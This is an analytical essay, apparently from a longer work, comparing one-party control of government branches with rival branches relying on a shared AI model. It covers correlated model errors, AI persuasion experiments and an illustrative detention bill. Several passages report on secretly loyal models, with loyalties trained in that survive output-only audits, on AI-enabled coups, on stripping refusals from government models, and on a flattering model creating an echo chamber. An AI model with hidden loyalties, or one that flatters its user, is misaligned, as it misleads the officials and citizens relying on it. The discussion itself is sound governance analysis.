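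Two versions of one model may be less independent than two different models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes two AI judges (models that grade other models' answers) trained from the same base model by the same method, with only the random starting point changed. The correlation between their errors was 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Different instructions and documents may make two offices' answers differ more than a different random starting point does.

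Forecasting is closer to policy advice than multiple-choice tests are. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. This figure exaggerates how much bad judgment the models share, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But all three models also overestimated the events' probabilities by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, which is a real shared bias.

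### How people respond to AI advice

In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues found that people who talked with a politically biased model tended to move toward its side, even if they supported the other party. The 299 participants were American Democrats and Republicans, and each talked with a liberal, conservative or neutral model. They gave their opinions on obscure political topics and, in the role of a mayor, divided money among city services. The obscure topics probably made participants easier to sway, since few had firm views on them. Officials, too, often ask AI about matters they do not know well.

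Talking with a model can also shift opinions about well-known candidates. Before the 2024 presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans talk with a model that favored either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. The researchers had told these models to persuade, which an official would not normally ask an assistant to do.

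Models may influence opinions without being instructed to. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the choice of model changed the political framing of answers to everyday questions. Its experiment with 1,523 participants found that models influenced political attitudes.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people in which a writing assistant's suggestions favored one side of a public issue. The writers' own attitudes shifted toward that side, even when they were warned about the bias.

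A warning about party bias seems to work better. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a model was less able to correct people's misconceptions if they had heard that it was biased toward the other party. The effect was strong on four topics and close to zero on two. Party rivalry could therefore protect officials from a shared model's errors, but it could also make them ignore the model when it is right.

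Experienced people may be harder to influence. Spiro examined 179 questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Human forecasts later moved toward the estimates of three AI models, but the forecasters' general movement toward the truth explained this. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it is weak evidence that the models had no influence. As a group, the forecasters were also more accurate than any of the models, so they had little reason to defer to one.

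### Judges with a shared chatbot

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, ran an experiment with 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan, about half the country's total. They randomly gave 1,197 of them JudgeGPT, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and a library of Pakistani law, and trained them to use it. Another 180 judges got the chatbot with only a general course on technology and law, and 182 got the course without the chatbot.

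Court districts resolved more cases when more of their judges had JudgeGPT and the training. The increase was about 6% at the median level of exposure, and the rate of appeals barely changed. Detection software classified more of the text in JudgeGPT users' opinions as AI-generated, although the estimate for the judges with targeted training was uncertain.

None of these results shows whether rulings moved toward the model's answers, or whether judges who shared the model began to decide similar cases alike. Mehmood and colleagues found little change in language about women or Islam, which is a much narrower test. The steady appeal rate may mean the decisions were sound, but litigants also have less reason to appeal if they expect the next judge to consult the same chatbot.

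The opinions seemed to improve slightly, but GPT graded them and may be biased toward text that a related model helped to write. Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample of its comparisons. Their combined assessment matched GPT's choice about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73%), so the grades probably reflect real differences in quality.

The targeted training also led judges to use the chatbot more for improving and summarizing text and less for open-ended legal questions, where mistakes are harder to check. Judges can therefore use a shared model heavily without relying much on its legal judgment.

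Judges can also disregard a tool. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues randomly varied whether a judge saw a computer-generated risk assessment of a newly arrested person. The assessments had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

### Asking one model to argue both sides

An office that shares a model with its rivals could tell it to argue against them, and models take on opposing roles easily. In *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (2025), AI models played the prosecutor, defense attorney and judge in Chinese trials, and evaluators compared them with the humans in the original trials. The simulated defense did well, and in one case it made a fuller argument than the human lawyer had. The simulated prosecutor beat the human at keeping questions lawful in only 40% of cases, and in one case the simulated judge failed to apply basic rules of legality.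 So the models could argue for a side, but they were less reliable at following and enforcing legal rules.

How a model plays its role can also change the outcome of a case. In an experiment in *Conversation Games and a Strategic View of the Turing Test* (2025), GPT-4o played the prosecutor, defense and judge in an invented criminal case. An ordinary prosecutor won 27% of 100 runs. A prosecutor that considered possible questions in advance and picked the one most likely to convince the judge won 64%. Because GPT-4o also played the judge, the prosecutor was partly predicting its own model's reactions, and it might have gained less with a different model as judge.

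A model can argue both sides of a case well without either side finding a factual mistake. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave AI models 300 real claims, each with a packet of evidence. One small model, judging alone, was right on 186. They then held hearings in which one role proposed findings, another looked for counter-evidence, and an auditor checked the quotations without knowing which conclusion they were meant to support.

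When a hearing reached a verdict, using it in place of the judge's raised the total to 195. But asking the original judge five times and taking the majority verdict gave 196 at a similar cost, so the roles helped about as much as simple repetition. Using an auditor from another model family did not make the hearings' verdicts more reliable or more independent of the judge. The models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which might perform better in these roles.

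Models are also bad at judging their own work. In their review of earlier research, Pavlíček and colleagues report that models tend to make their answers worse when they revise them without new information, and that models grading summaries prefer the ones they wrote. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models accepted wrong answers it would also have given, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. If a ministry drafts a rule with an AI model and a court's staff check it with the same model, the staff may miss the draft's mistakes for the same reason.

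### The case for a shared algorithm

Algorithmic monoculture is a situation in which everyone making a certain kind of decision relies on the same algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that it is less harmful than many people think. Their main example is hiring.

Critics such as Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman fear that a person rejected by a shared algorithm will be shut out everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each ranked real résumés with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants may have been less qualified, so model errors may not explain the whole difference.

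Hedden and Raghavan reply that getting a job matters more than getting an interview, and that the number of people hired depends on the number of jobs. Firms with the same ranking cannot all hire the same person, so the next firm takes the runner-up. With three candidates and two jobs, one candidate stays unemployed whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A biased shared algorithm could exclude a whole social group, but several separate algorithms can together do the same. Bias may also be easier to find in one algorithm than in many.

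They also find objections about personal agency inconclusive. A shared algorithm gives applicants one target to manipulate, but an applicant can also manipulate a single firm's algorithm. Separate systems give people more chances to reapply and improve their results, but this mostly helps those with the time and money to do so.

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Separate decision-makers can notice different things, and together they may choose better candidates than one algorithm would. Separate decision-makers also explore more. If a good option does badly at first by chance, people who all follow the same information may abandon it, while people with separate information may keep trying it. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, separate algorithms did better on both counts.

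This objection holds only if the shared algorithm is roughly as good as each of the separate ones. A much better shared algorithm may be worth the loss of variety, although it would have to be extremely good to match several fully independent bodies. Hedden and Raghavan add that real algorithms share errors, which reduces the advantage of having several. One could also combine the separate algorithms into one that averages their estimates. This approach chose candidates best in their simulations, though they doubt that it would always be practical.

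Much of this defense is weaker for branches of government. Hiring one candidate leaves fewer jobs for the others, but there is no similar limit on how many harmful measures a legislature, an executive and a court can all approve. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge this difference for film awards, where every jury could honor the same actor, and leave criminal justice to later research. Averaging may also produce a better answer, but it is a poor substitute for a check because a court that must accept the average can no longer refuse.

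Hedden and Raghavan also expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm profits from finding a good candidate its rivals have overlooked. A branch of government has a similar incentive only if someone in it benefits from exposing another branch's mistakes.

### Rivals, deadlines and careers

Shared errors may be less dangerous in government than laboratory tasks suggest, because most participants in the experiments had no opponent looking for their mistakes. In the Mississippi and New Jersey cases, lawyers noticed the false statements in the judges' orders. An opposing party or a journalist can likewise find errors in a bill. Many official questions also have no agreed correct answer. Two models may both classify a telephone record as "relevant" to an investigation, and informed people may still disagree about whether that is wrong.

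Other pressures could make the danger greater. A participant in an experiment can usually take time to think, while a congressional aide may have an hour to summarize a long amendment. If everyone in the building relies on the same model, departing from it may also be riskier for the aide's career than following it, because the aide may be blamed alone for a mistake that colleagues didn't make too. But judges who have seen colleagues embarrassed by invented citations may check more carefully than any volunteer would.

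Most of these experiments were also too short to show whether an office that relies on AI for years stops training its own experts. Mexico's Congress similarly neglected its audit office during decades of one-party rule.

In a more realistic experiment, researchers could have three teams play a ministry, a legislative committee and a court, and plant a serious error in the documents they all receive. The three teams would share one model in some groups, use different models in others, and work without AI in the rest. Researchers could reward teams for exposing one another's mistakes, set tight deadlines, and count how often the error got past all three.

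## Party control and shared AI compared

A test like that would show directly whether a shared model weakens the checks between branches. Until somebody runs one, any lesson drawn from party history is partly inference. Political scientists know much about how parties bind institutions, and computer scientists have measured how AI models' errors coincide, but neither group has observed a legislature, an executive and a court relying on one model for years.

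### What several approvals are worth

The safest lesson to carry over from party control to shared AI is that approvals from a legislature, an executive and a court amount to three judgments only if each body formed its own. Suppose half of a government's doubtful rules are lawful, and a careful reviewer judges them correctly 85% of the time. When two independent reviewers both find a rule lawful, it is about 97% likely to be lawful. If the second reviewer only repeats the first, the figure stays at 85%, whether he was following party orders or both reviewers copied the same AI summary.

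The evidence for applying this lesson to AI is fairly strong. Kim and colleagues found that even models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer, and two offices using one model should make the same mistakes at least as often if they give it the same documents. Nobody knows how often offices do that, so the lesson is better supported as a general principle than as a description of any real government.

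Agreement between branches is also harder to discount when it comes from a shared AI system. A judge who knows that one party holds the presidency and Congress can treat Congress's support for the president with some suspicion. To do the same with AI, she would have to know whether a committee's staff and an agency's lawyers had typed much the same thing into a chatbot.

### Influences outside the constitution

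The US Constitution mentions neither political parties nor AI. In a separation of powers case, a court typically asks whether one branch has taken or blocked a power that belongs to another. When a congressional committee's lawyer and a judge's clerk consult the same chatbot, neither branch has taken anything from the other, so a court applying this test would probably find no violation.

That is a prediction, but the few rulings on judges' use of such tools are consistent with it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime using a method its maker kept secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court still let judges consider the program's scores, as long as they received warnings about its limits and did not let the scores determine the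 sentence. Like Colombia's Constitutional Court in the ChatGPT case, the Wisconsin court was deciding whether one judge had used a tool properly. It had no reason to ask which other public bodies relied on COMPAS.

The law may restrict the use of AI least at the top of the executive. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, expects presidents to consult their own AI system, fed with data from across the government. He points out that most restrictions on federal use of AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which a president need not follow. Some statutes would still apply. For example, the Presidential Records Act may cover some of the questions put to the system and its answers, and Congress could make the system's funding depend on keeping those records.

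The law likewise covers party influence only in part. American law regulates how parties raise money and run primaries, but it barely addresses what a president may ask of a senator from his own party. A constitutional court can therefore enforce every formal boundary between the branches and still miss what connects them, whether that is a party or a shared AI system.

### How much officials depend on it

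A party can hold every elected branch without controlling them all, as the divided Democrats of the mid-twentieth century showed. Similarly, a shared AI system matters little if officials seldom use it or if they check its output. Only a minority of the federal judges surveyed in 2025 used AI at least weekly, and training steered Pakistani judges away from asking it open legal questions.

There is reasonably good evidence, for both parties and shared AI, that the strength of a common influence matters more than its presence. That strength is much easier to measure for parties, because anyone can count how often members of Congress vote with their party, but outsiders cannot track how often an office adopts a chatbot's answer.

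Party control and shared AI are probably also strongest on different questions. A party presses hardest on what its leaders care about and leaves most divorce cases to the judge. People are more likely to rely on AI when a text is long, the subject is unfamiliar and time is short. A judge will probably read the papers in a famous case herself.

If this guess about officials' habits is right, shared AI would weaken the checks on dull technical provisions but leave major political fights fairly well checked. Some technical provisions matter a great deal. The telephone records program, for example, depended on the word "relevant" in a law about business records.

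### Powers that nobody uses

Mexico's deputies began using their dormant legal powers within months of the PRI losing its majority, but they had to hire outside help to examine a bank rescue. A legislature that relied on AI for years would also keep its legal powers, and it might still be willing to challenge the executive. But it could lose the people who know how to read a budget without help, and electing more combative members would not replace them.

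The Mexican precedent therefore applies only partly to shared AI. In both cases, a legislature can keep its formal powers without using them, but it recovers the motive to use them much faster than the skill to do so. Whether AI would erode officials' skills is still largely untested.

AI could also make the other branches less dependent on the executive for expertise. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) asks whether it could give courts and Congress expertise comparable to the executive's, and whether the usual reason for deferring to agencies, their greater expertise, would then still hold. In 1998 a good model might have let Mexico's deputies start examining the bank rescue themselves while they looked for an auditor. It would have been less useful if the finance ministry had used the same model to prepare its figures.

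### Wanting and noticing

A party makes officials want the same things, or act as if they did, while an AI model mostly affects what they notice and how they reason about it. Under party government, branches stop resisting each other once one group controls them, but this lesson doesn't apply to a model that rival parties share. An opposition senator who uses the president's favorite chatbot still wants to beat the president, and her staff can ask it for the weakest points in his bill. Models readily take on an opposing role, whereas a deputy in Stalin's time could not ask the party to help him defeat its budget.

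The opposition senator's staff would still be using the same AI model as the president's staff to look for faults. Pavlíček and colleagues found that giving models opposed roles helped about as much as simple repetition. An opposition aide would therefore probably find the faults the model can detect and miss many of the others, though the experiment is only a rough guide to Congress.

An old Chinese story illustrates the difference between the two problems. Zhao Gao, chief minister at the end of the Qin dynasty, brought a deer to court and told the emperor it was a horse. Some officials agreed, some kept quiet, and some said it was a deer. Zhao later had those who called it a deer prosecuted. Everyone at court could see the animal, and the officials who called it a horse did so because they were afraid of him. Party discipline can produce this kind of agreement. Officials who shared an AI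 system might instead call the deer a horse sincerely, because they had never seen it and had all read the same mistaken description.

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) retells the story in a wider discussion of AI in government, and argues that a ruler can keep the formal right to decide while real power passes to whoever selects and drafts his papers. Two of Niu's other examples more closely resemble how officials use AI. In the later Tang dynasty, emperors had palace eunuchs carry urgent military papers past a slow civil service, and the eunuchs came to decide which reports an emperor saw first. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister to hold all executive power himself, but one man could not deal with so many documents. Secretaries later began attaching a proposed reply to each document, which the emperor could approve in red ink or replace with his own. Approving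 a reply was much quicker than writing a new one, which required working through the problem from the start.

An AI system does something like both of the Ming secretaries' jobs when it picks the documents for a summary and writes the first draft of a memo. The secretaries are a better precedent for shared AI than a ruling party is, because they didn't need to threaten anyone. But the emperor was one ruler with one secretariat. Niu's mechanism would join a legislature, an executive and a court with separate staffs only if the same AI system selected documents and wrote drafts for all three. This is an inference from Niu's history, which contains no such case.

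Niu also offers some statistics, which add little. They cover ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024 and track whether a public database recorded any AI failure in a country in a given year. A rise of 0.1 on the United Nations' 0-to-1 index of online public services was associated with about a 10-percentage-point lower chance of a recorded failure the next year. With only 80 observations, this result was not statistically significant by the usual standard. A second method gave a significant result but could use only six of the countries.

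Niu suggests that efficient administrations absorb their failures before the public hears of them, but accepts that they may just have fewer failures. The index also measures how well governments provide services online, which is different from officials taking advice from AI.

### Orders and obedience

A party can end an official's career by refusing to nominate him, but a chatbot has no such power over an official who ignores its advice. The history of party rewards and punishments is therefore a poor guide to an AI system that officials use as an adviser, though a better guide to one that a leader uses to give orders.

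Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture at the University of Toledo, starts from the unitary executive theory, which holds that all executive power belongs to the president personally. No president has been able to exercise that power fully, because one person cannot supervise nearly three million employees. Rozenshtein imagines an AI model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. It could check every memo in every agency against what the president would probably want, even on matters the president had never thought about, such as wetlands permits or organic food labeling.

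With Rozenshtein's model, a leader could have a position on everything. This would go further than party-states did, since even China's party committees left most ordinary disputes to judges.

Rozenshtein says the technology for all this exists or soon will. His nearest real example is from early 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting office, used a Meta model to classify federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. That is a much smaller task than steering every agency's decisions, so the lecture is better evidence of what a president might attempt than of what AI has done to the executive branch.

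DiNapoli replies that the larger change would come from information flowing up to one model in the Oval Office, rather than from the president's opinions flowing down. He worries that a model that tends to flatter its user could create an echo chamber around the president. Both accounts describe a more united executive, but Congress and the courts still choose their own tools, so neither account describes a model shared by all three branches.

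A more united executive could still weaken the other branches by withholding information from them. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders or leak them to the press. They argue that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) would do neither by default. The public learned of the telephone records program because Edward Snowden leaked it, and an agency staffed mostly by obedient AI agents might have kept it secret longer.

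Party leaders never had followers as reliable as an obedient AI would be. Poland's small parties deserted the communists in 1989, and many of the deputies who turned against Gorbachev belonged to his own party. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group might seize power, warns that AI could replace even a coup's loyal supporters, so the new rulers would no longer depend on anybody. These arguments assume that AI will obey, which commercial models don't always do. Copilot, for example, refused when a House aide asked it to criticize political opponents. But a government that builds or adapts its own model could try to remove such refusals.

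### Leaders, programs and hidden loyalties

A party has leaders and a program, so it pushes the branches in a direction that people can recognize. An ordinary AI model may only give the branches the same blind spots. If its errors help the government on one bill and hurt it on the next, both parties have a reason to want them corrected. Earlier experiments found that some models lean toward one side in politics, but this lean is much looser than a party's program. Party rule is therefore mostly a poor precedent for shared AI, unless somebody has deliberately given the model a direction.

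*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper from a 2026 machine learning conference, calls a model secretly loyal if it advances the interests of a particular person, company or state and nobody has told its users or auditors. If every branch of government used such a model, it would be the nearest AI equivalent of a party-state. Whoever it served could influence a legislature, a ministry and a court without appointing anyone to any of them. Forethought compares a model like this to a human spy, who may claim to respect the law while working for a small group.

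In one respect, a secretly loyal model would be harder to resist than a party. A Chinese judge who receives a memo from a party committee knows where it came from, even if the public does not. Officials with a secretly loyal model would serve somebody without knowing it, so they would have no reason to be on guard. In the experiments on political bias, people were harder to persuade once they had heard that the model favored the other party.

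In other respects a shared AI would be much weaker than a party. It could leave out an objection or recommend a friendly witness, but it could not make a senator vote for anything. If it tilted its advice too far, somebody would probably notice, so its owner might have to tilt it only on questions that were already close. We can only guess how well this would work in a real government.

There is better evidence that people could build a model with a secret loyalty. According to the position paper, researchers can already train secret loyalties into models that anyone can download, and these survive tests that examine only a model's answers. The paper also mentions a commercial model that regularly consulted one individual's views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. Its maker called this unintended. Because people could discover the behavior, it is a poor example of a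 secret loyalty, but it does show how easily one person's opinions can get into a widely used product.

According to the paper, governance, market pressure and public scrutiny should be able to cope with open loyalties, such as instructions in a company's published rules for its model, but not with hidden ones. The PRI is an example of why openness helps, because voters knew it was in charge and could therefore punish it.

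### Ending the influence

Elections are the main remedy for party control in a democracy, and they have no direct counterpart for shared AI. American voters ended unified Republican government in November 2018 by giving Democrats the House. They knew which party was in power, and the Constitution required an election in which they could remove it. Voters don't elect an AI system, and even officials may not know that one has been used. In Porto Alegre, the council passed an ordinance without knowing that ChatGPT had written it.

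But officials can cancel a contract faster than voters can remove a party. President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in one day, though the courts then slowed him down. Without a new supermajority, the judges Fidesz chose would have stayed for years after it lost power.

Cancelling a contract with an AI supplier may change less than expected. Voters who remove a party usually get leaders who want different things, but an office that changes suppliers may get many of the same errors, because rival companies' models share many of them. Laws and rulings that officials wrote with the old model's help also stay in force until someone reviews and changes them.

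### Who is left outside

Under unified government, an American opposition party keeps its seats, staff and press contacts, and it will publicize any mistake it finds. It would be just as free to do so if the branches shared an AI system. But opposition researchers, reporters and voters may all use the same model as the government, so they could miss the same mistakes. In this respect shared AI could be worse than unified government, although no study has traced one error across the government and these groups.

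People harmed by a policy can recognize the harm without a model's help, which ought to limit the damage, but they may struggle to get anyone to listen. Niu cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used automated calculations to claim debts from welfare recipients and left them to prove that they owed nothing. Although Australia has free elections and a free press, the scheme ran for years before the government abandoned it.

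The economist Tyler Cowen considered the opposite problem, AI that not everyone can use, in the Marginal Revolution post *AGI and the division of powers within government* (2023). He imagined systems that could assess policies better than human analysts, plan election campaigns and write better Supreme Court opinions. If such a system were expensive, or if the government restricted it for security reasons, somebody would have to decide who could use it. Cowen asked whether a president could keep it from members of Congress, and whether a party that won the presidency and both chambers would have a monopoly on it. He also asked whether the opposition in Britain would get equal access, and whether a tiny coalition partner would.

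Cowen left these questions open, but they show how AI could reinforce party control as well as resemble it. A ruling party with the only good model would notice things its opponents could not and choose what to tell them. He thought few such questions would arise if everyone could use the same service. He was right about access, but a service open to everyone is also the most likely to give them all the same blind spot.

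So far Congress has approved and bought its own chatbots, and the president's order against Anthropic did not change the House's list of approved chatbots. But two bodies with the same product do not have quite equal access to its abilities, because the one with more money can run a model for longer on a hard question or give it better data. O'Keefe and colleagues expect the executive to gain more from AI than Congress does, because it has more tasks to give AI and acts as one body, while Congress has hundreds of members who disagree. This too is a forecast, but it is based on features of the two branches that are much older than AI.

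### Checks that need the same ability

Rost gives the most general account of how several checks can fail at once, using a central bank as his example. The bank publishes its reasoning, its leaders must answer questions from legislators, and politicians can eventually replace them. If the published reasoning is unclear, the legislators' questions may still work. But all three checks need somebody outside the bank who can tell whether it is doing its job. Rost argues that nobody could tell this about a superintelligent authority, one far more capable than any human institution, so all three checks would fail together.

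He extends the argument to political legitimacy, which on one view requires citizens to be able to follow the reasons for a decision, and to freedom from domination, which requires them to be able to contest it. Both depend on people's ability to judge the authority for themselves, even though they seem separate from accountability.

An obvious objection is that Rost assumes his conclusion: he defines the authority as beyond human understanding and then finds that people cannot oversee it. Rost replies that he has not rigged the framework to condemn everything, because it gives mixed results for existing institutions such as central banks and the European Commission. This shows that the framework can distinguish between ordinary institutions, but it does not make the superintelligence case much less circular. His observation that checks with different names can depend on one ability is still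 useful.

That observation applies to shared AI with some changes. Rost's paper has no data, and it concerns a single system with binding authority, while a chatbot in a committee office only gives advice. But if an auditor, a committee and a court could assess an agency's work only by asking the model the agency had used, their checks would all depend on that model's ability, even if it were no more capable than a good lawyer. This dependence need not be permanent, since the auditor could still go back to the original records with enough time and training.

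Party control usually fails for reasons other than a loss of skill. A Soviet judge might have seen that a case was weak. Rost's argument is therefore a better guide to heavy reliance on AI than to party rule, and it supports treating the loss of skill as a serious danger. Rost suggests that several systems with different goals might check one another. The evidence on shared errors makes this less promising, because models from different companies would need to make different errors as well as have different goals.

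### An emergency detention power

A hypothetical bill shows how each arrangement would handle the same flaw. Suppose hackers black out several cities and the executive asks for the power to detain people who helped them. Its bill openly lets it hold a suspect for 14 days without a hearing. A clause near the end lets it renew the detention on "new information," and a definition forty pages earlier counts an updated assessment of old evidence as new information. Together, the clause and the definition let the government hold a person indefinitely. The executive wants the bill, so only the legislature and the courts can stop the renewal clause.

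Under divided government, the president's opponents have the votes to change the bill and a reason to search it for faults. Their lawyers will probably find the renewal clause if they have time. They could still leave it in out of fear, which may also be why Congress authorized force almost unanimously in September 2001.

Under unified government, members of the majority may also see the clause but decide that the week after a blackout is a bad time to embarrass their president. The opposition can explain the problem to reporters, and a few dissenters in the majority might be enough to remove the clause. The courts might not help. Rozenshtein treats *Youngstown* and *Hamdi* as exceptions to the courts' long habit of deferring to presidents in emergencies, from the Civil War to Trump's travel ban.

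In a party-state, the leadership would have settled the text before the assembly met. Ministries might argue over who would run the detention centers. A ministry lawyer might notice the renewal clause and keep quiet, or think it useful. A judge who doubted it was lawful would probably consult his superiors and then apply it.

Now suppose rival parties control the branches, but both parties' staffs and later a judge's clerk ask the same AI model what is dangerous in the bill. The model lists the missing hearing, the vague word "helped" and the lack of access to a lawyer, but does not connect the renewal clause with the definition. The parties argue sincerely about the 14 days, and the law passes with the renewal clause in it. Even the executive may not have understood what the law gave it.

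The table uses made-up numbers to illustrate the difference. The legislature and the court each have a 70% chance of noticing the renewal clause, and either may notice it without acting. In the first three rows, they notice it independently of each other. In the last row, both follow the model completely, so either both notice it or neither does.

| Setting | Legislature acts if it notices | Court acts if it notices | Chance the clause survives | Chance it survives once both know about it |
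|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided government | 90% | 90% | 14% | 1% |
| Unified government | 30% | 90% | 29% | 7% |
| Party-state | 5% | 5% | 93% | 90% |
| Rival parties, one model | 90% | 90% | 31% | 1% |

Unified government and the shared model let the clause through about equally often, but for different reasons. Under unified government, the legislature often sees the problem and does nothing. With the shared model, nearly all the failures happen because nobody sees it. Once a newspaper explains the clause, the rival parties almost certainly remove it, while the party-state almost certainly keeps it. If a unified government also relied on the shared model, the clause would survive 35% of the time, slightly more often than under either condition alone.

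Better AI would help the rival parties too. If the shared model found the clause 90% of the time, the clause would survive in only 11% of cases, fewer than when two divided branches read the bill for themselves and each notice it 70% of the time. The same improvement would lower the clause's survival rate in the party-state only from 93% to 91%. These results depend on invented numbers, and they assume complete reliance on a model, which is much more than most federal judges reported in 2025. But under any similar numbers, better information would help rivals who share a model far more than officials who share a party.

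Somebody still has to find the clause. If the government holds its first prisoner for a fifteenth day, his family or a lawyer will have a strong reason to read the law closely, provided they know where he is. A secretly loyal model could make the clause harder to find by omitting it from all its summaries, including those for reporters. But it could not change the printed law, and the president's rivals would still have every reason to act on the clause once someone found it.

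## Remedies for weak checks under one party, and their AI counterparts

Most remedies for one-party government give legal powers to people who already want to resist the ruling party. A remedy for branches that share an AI system also has to help someone notice that something is wrong. Rights to demand information from the government can do both.

### Opposition rights and equal access to AI

Opposition rights are powers that a minority party can use without winning a vote. Fontana, in *Government in Opposition*, found that dozens of democracies have rules that give losing parties a share of governing power. Levinson and Pildes proposed giving the minority party in Congress oversight tools during unified government, according to NYU Law Magazine.

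Germany's constitution requires the Bundestag, the main chamber of parliament, to open an inquiry if a quarter of its members demand one. A quarter of a committee's members can also force a hearing and call witnesses. After the 2013 election, the two largest groups governed together and left the opposition with 127 of 631 seats, too few to demand an inquiry. In 2014 the coalition changed the chamber's rules so that 120 members could demand one during that term. The Left Party wanted a firmer guarantee, but in 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the constitution did not require one, so the opposition had this power only because the majority granted it.

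In France, sixty deputies or sixty senators can refer a law to the Constitutional Council before it takes effect. After the Socialists won the presidency and a majority of deputies in 1981, opposition members referred a law nationalizing banks and industrial companies. The Council blocked it in January 1982, mainly because it offered shareholders too little compensation, and parliament passed a more generous version within weeks. The referral worked partly because right-wing leaders had appointed the Council's members. The same power would have helped much less in Orbán's Hungary, where the ruling party had chosen the judges.

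British opposition parties choose the subject of debate in the House of Commons on twenty days of each session. On one of these days, in April 2009, the Commons voted 267 to 246 to let more Gurkhas, Nepalese soldiers who had served in the British army, settle in the country. The governing Labour Party had a majority, but some of its members rebelled, and the government conceded within a month. But such votes are not usually binding, and in 2017 Theresa May's government began telling its members to abstain, so losing them did it little harm.

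An opposition member also chairs the Commons' Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending. In Fontana's best example, the committee's questions in 2005 and 2006 led to the discovery that the Home Office had released foreign prisoners without considering whether to deport them. Tony Blair, who had a comfortable majority, removed his home secretary over it.

The nearest American rule lets seven members of the House committee overseeing government operations, or five members of its Senate counterpart, demand information from an executive agency. In 2004 Henry Waxman, a Democrat, used it to press for cost estimates of a new Medicare drug program. Fontana reports that the figures embarrassed the Bush administration, but Congress had already passed the program. The rule is also hard to enforce. In 2017 the executive refused House Democrats' request for records about a government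 building leased to President Trump's hotel company. An appeals court let them sue in 2020, but they dropped the case in 2023 after the Supreme Court agreed to hear it. The Court then vacated the appeals court's ruling.

A minority can often get information more easily from the Government Accountability Office, which gives requests from a committee's senior minority member the same priority as requests from its chair. That is the office's own policy, so a future head could change it.

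Fontana wants opposition rights to be compulsory because leaders tend to honor informal ones only when it suits them. His example is Blair, who cut Prime Minister's Questions from two sessions a week to one without changing any law. The example is weaker than it looks, since the single session was twice as long. Fontana would also reserve these rights for losing parties, because a large majority can crowd the opposition out of a procedure open to everyone.

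One objection to rules that let a minority change policy, raised by the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, is that the minority's decisions won't last if the majority can reverse them the next day. Rights to information have more lasting effects, because a majority cannot make the public forget what an inquiry has revealed.

A more serious objection is that a party hostile to democracy could use these powers too. Fontana calls this the Weimar problem, because the Nazis used ministries they controlled as a minority party to suppress their opponents. He thinks power often moderates such parties and that stable democracies have less to fear. But a threshold high enough to exclude one party can also exclude its rivals. Since 2025, neither the far-right AfD nor the Greens and the Left together have had the 158 members needed to demand a Bundestag inquiry, and the two sides do not cooperate.

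The natural counterpart for AI is to give opposition and oversight bodies a model as good as the government's. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, warned in an interview recorded in December 2025 that checks designed for human speed may not work against a government with a vast AI workforce. Her interviewer, Qureshi, lists giving several branches access to the best AI among the measures that excite her.

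Britain gives opposition parties public money for their parliamentary work. A legislature could similarly pay for enough computing to let these parties run an AI model for as long as a ministry does. It could also let a committee's minority put its own questions and documents to any AI system the majority used, and print the answers in the committee's report. Both proposals are inferences from remedies for weak checks under one party.

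Equal access has a drawback when everyone gets the same system. An opposition aide who used to read bills herself may start reading the model's summary instead, and the legislature could lose the one person who would have noticed what the summary left out. Hadshar adds that useful tools can help the wrong people. Software that helps citizens coordinate could also help a group planning a coup.

### Supermajorities and different models

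A supermajority rule forces a ruling party without enough seats of its own to win some of its opponents' votes. Germany's two chambers each choose half of the Federal Constitutional Court's judges by a two-thirds vote. In practice the main parties share the nominations, so opposition parties help choose the judges who will review the government's laws.

Requiring a two-thirds vote to elect judges can delay appointments. In July 2025 the Bundestag called off the election of three judges after Christian Democrats objected to a nominee of the Social Democrats, their coalition partners. It filled the seats in September, after the nominee had withdrawn. The rule also does not constrain a party that holds two thirds of the seats, as Fidesz did in Hungary.

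In 2004, the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed that Congress should have to renew a president's emergency powers by growing majorities. A simple majority would be enough at first, but later renewals would need 60%, then 70%, then 80%. A party with 53 of the 100 senators would need 7 votes from outside the party to reach 60%, 17 to reach 70% and 27 to reach 80%. At the 80% stage, 21 senators could end the powers by voting no, even if the danger were real.

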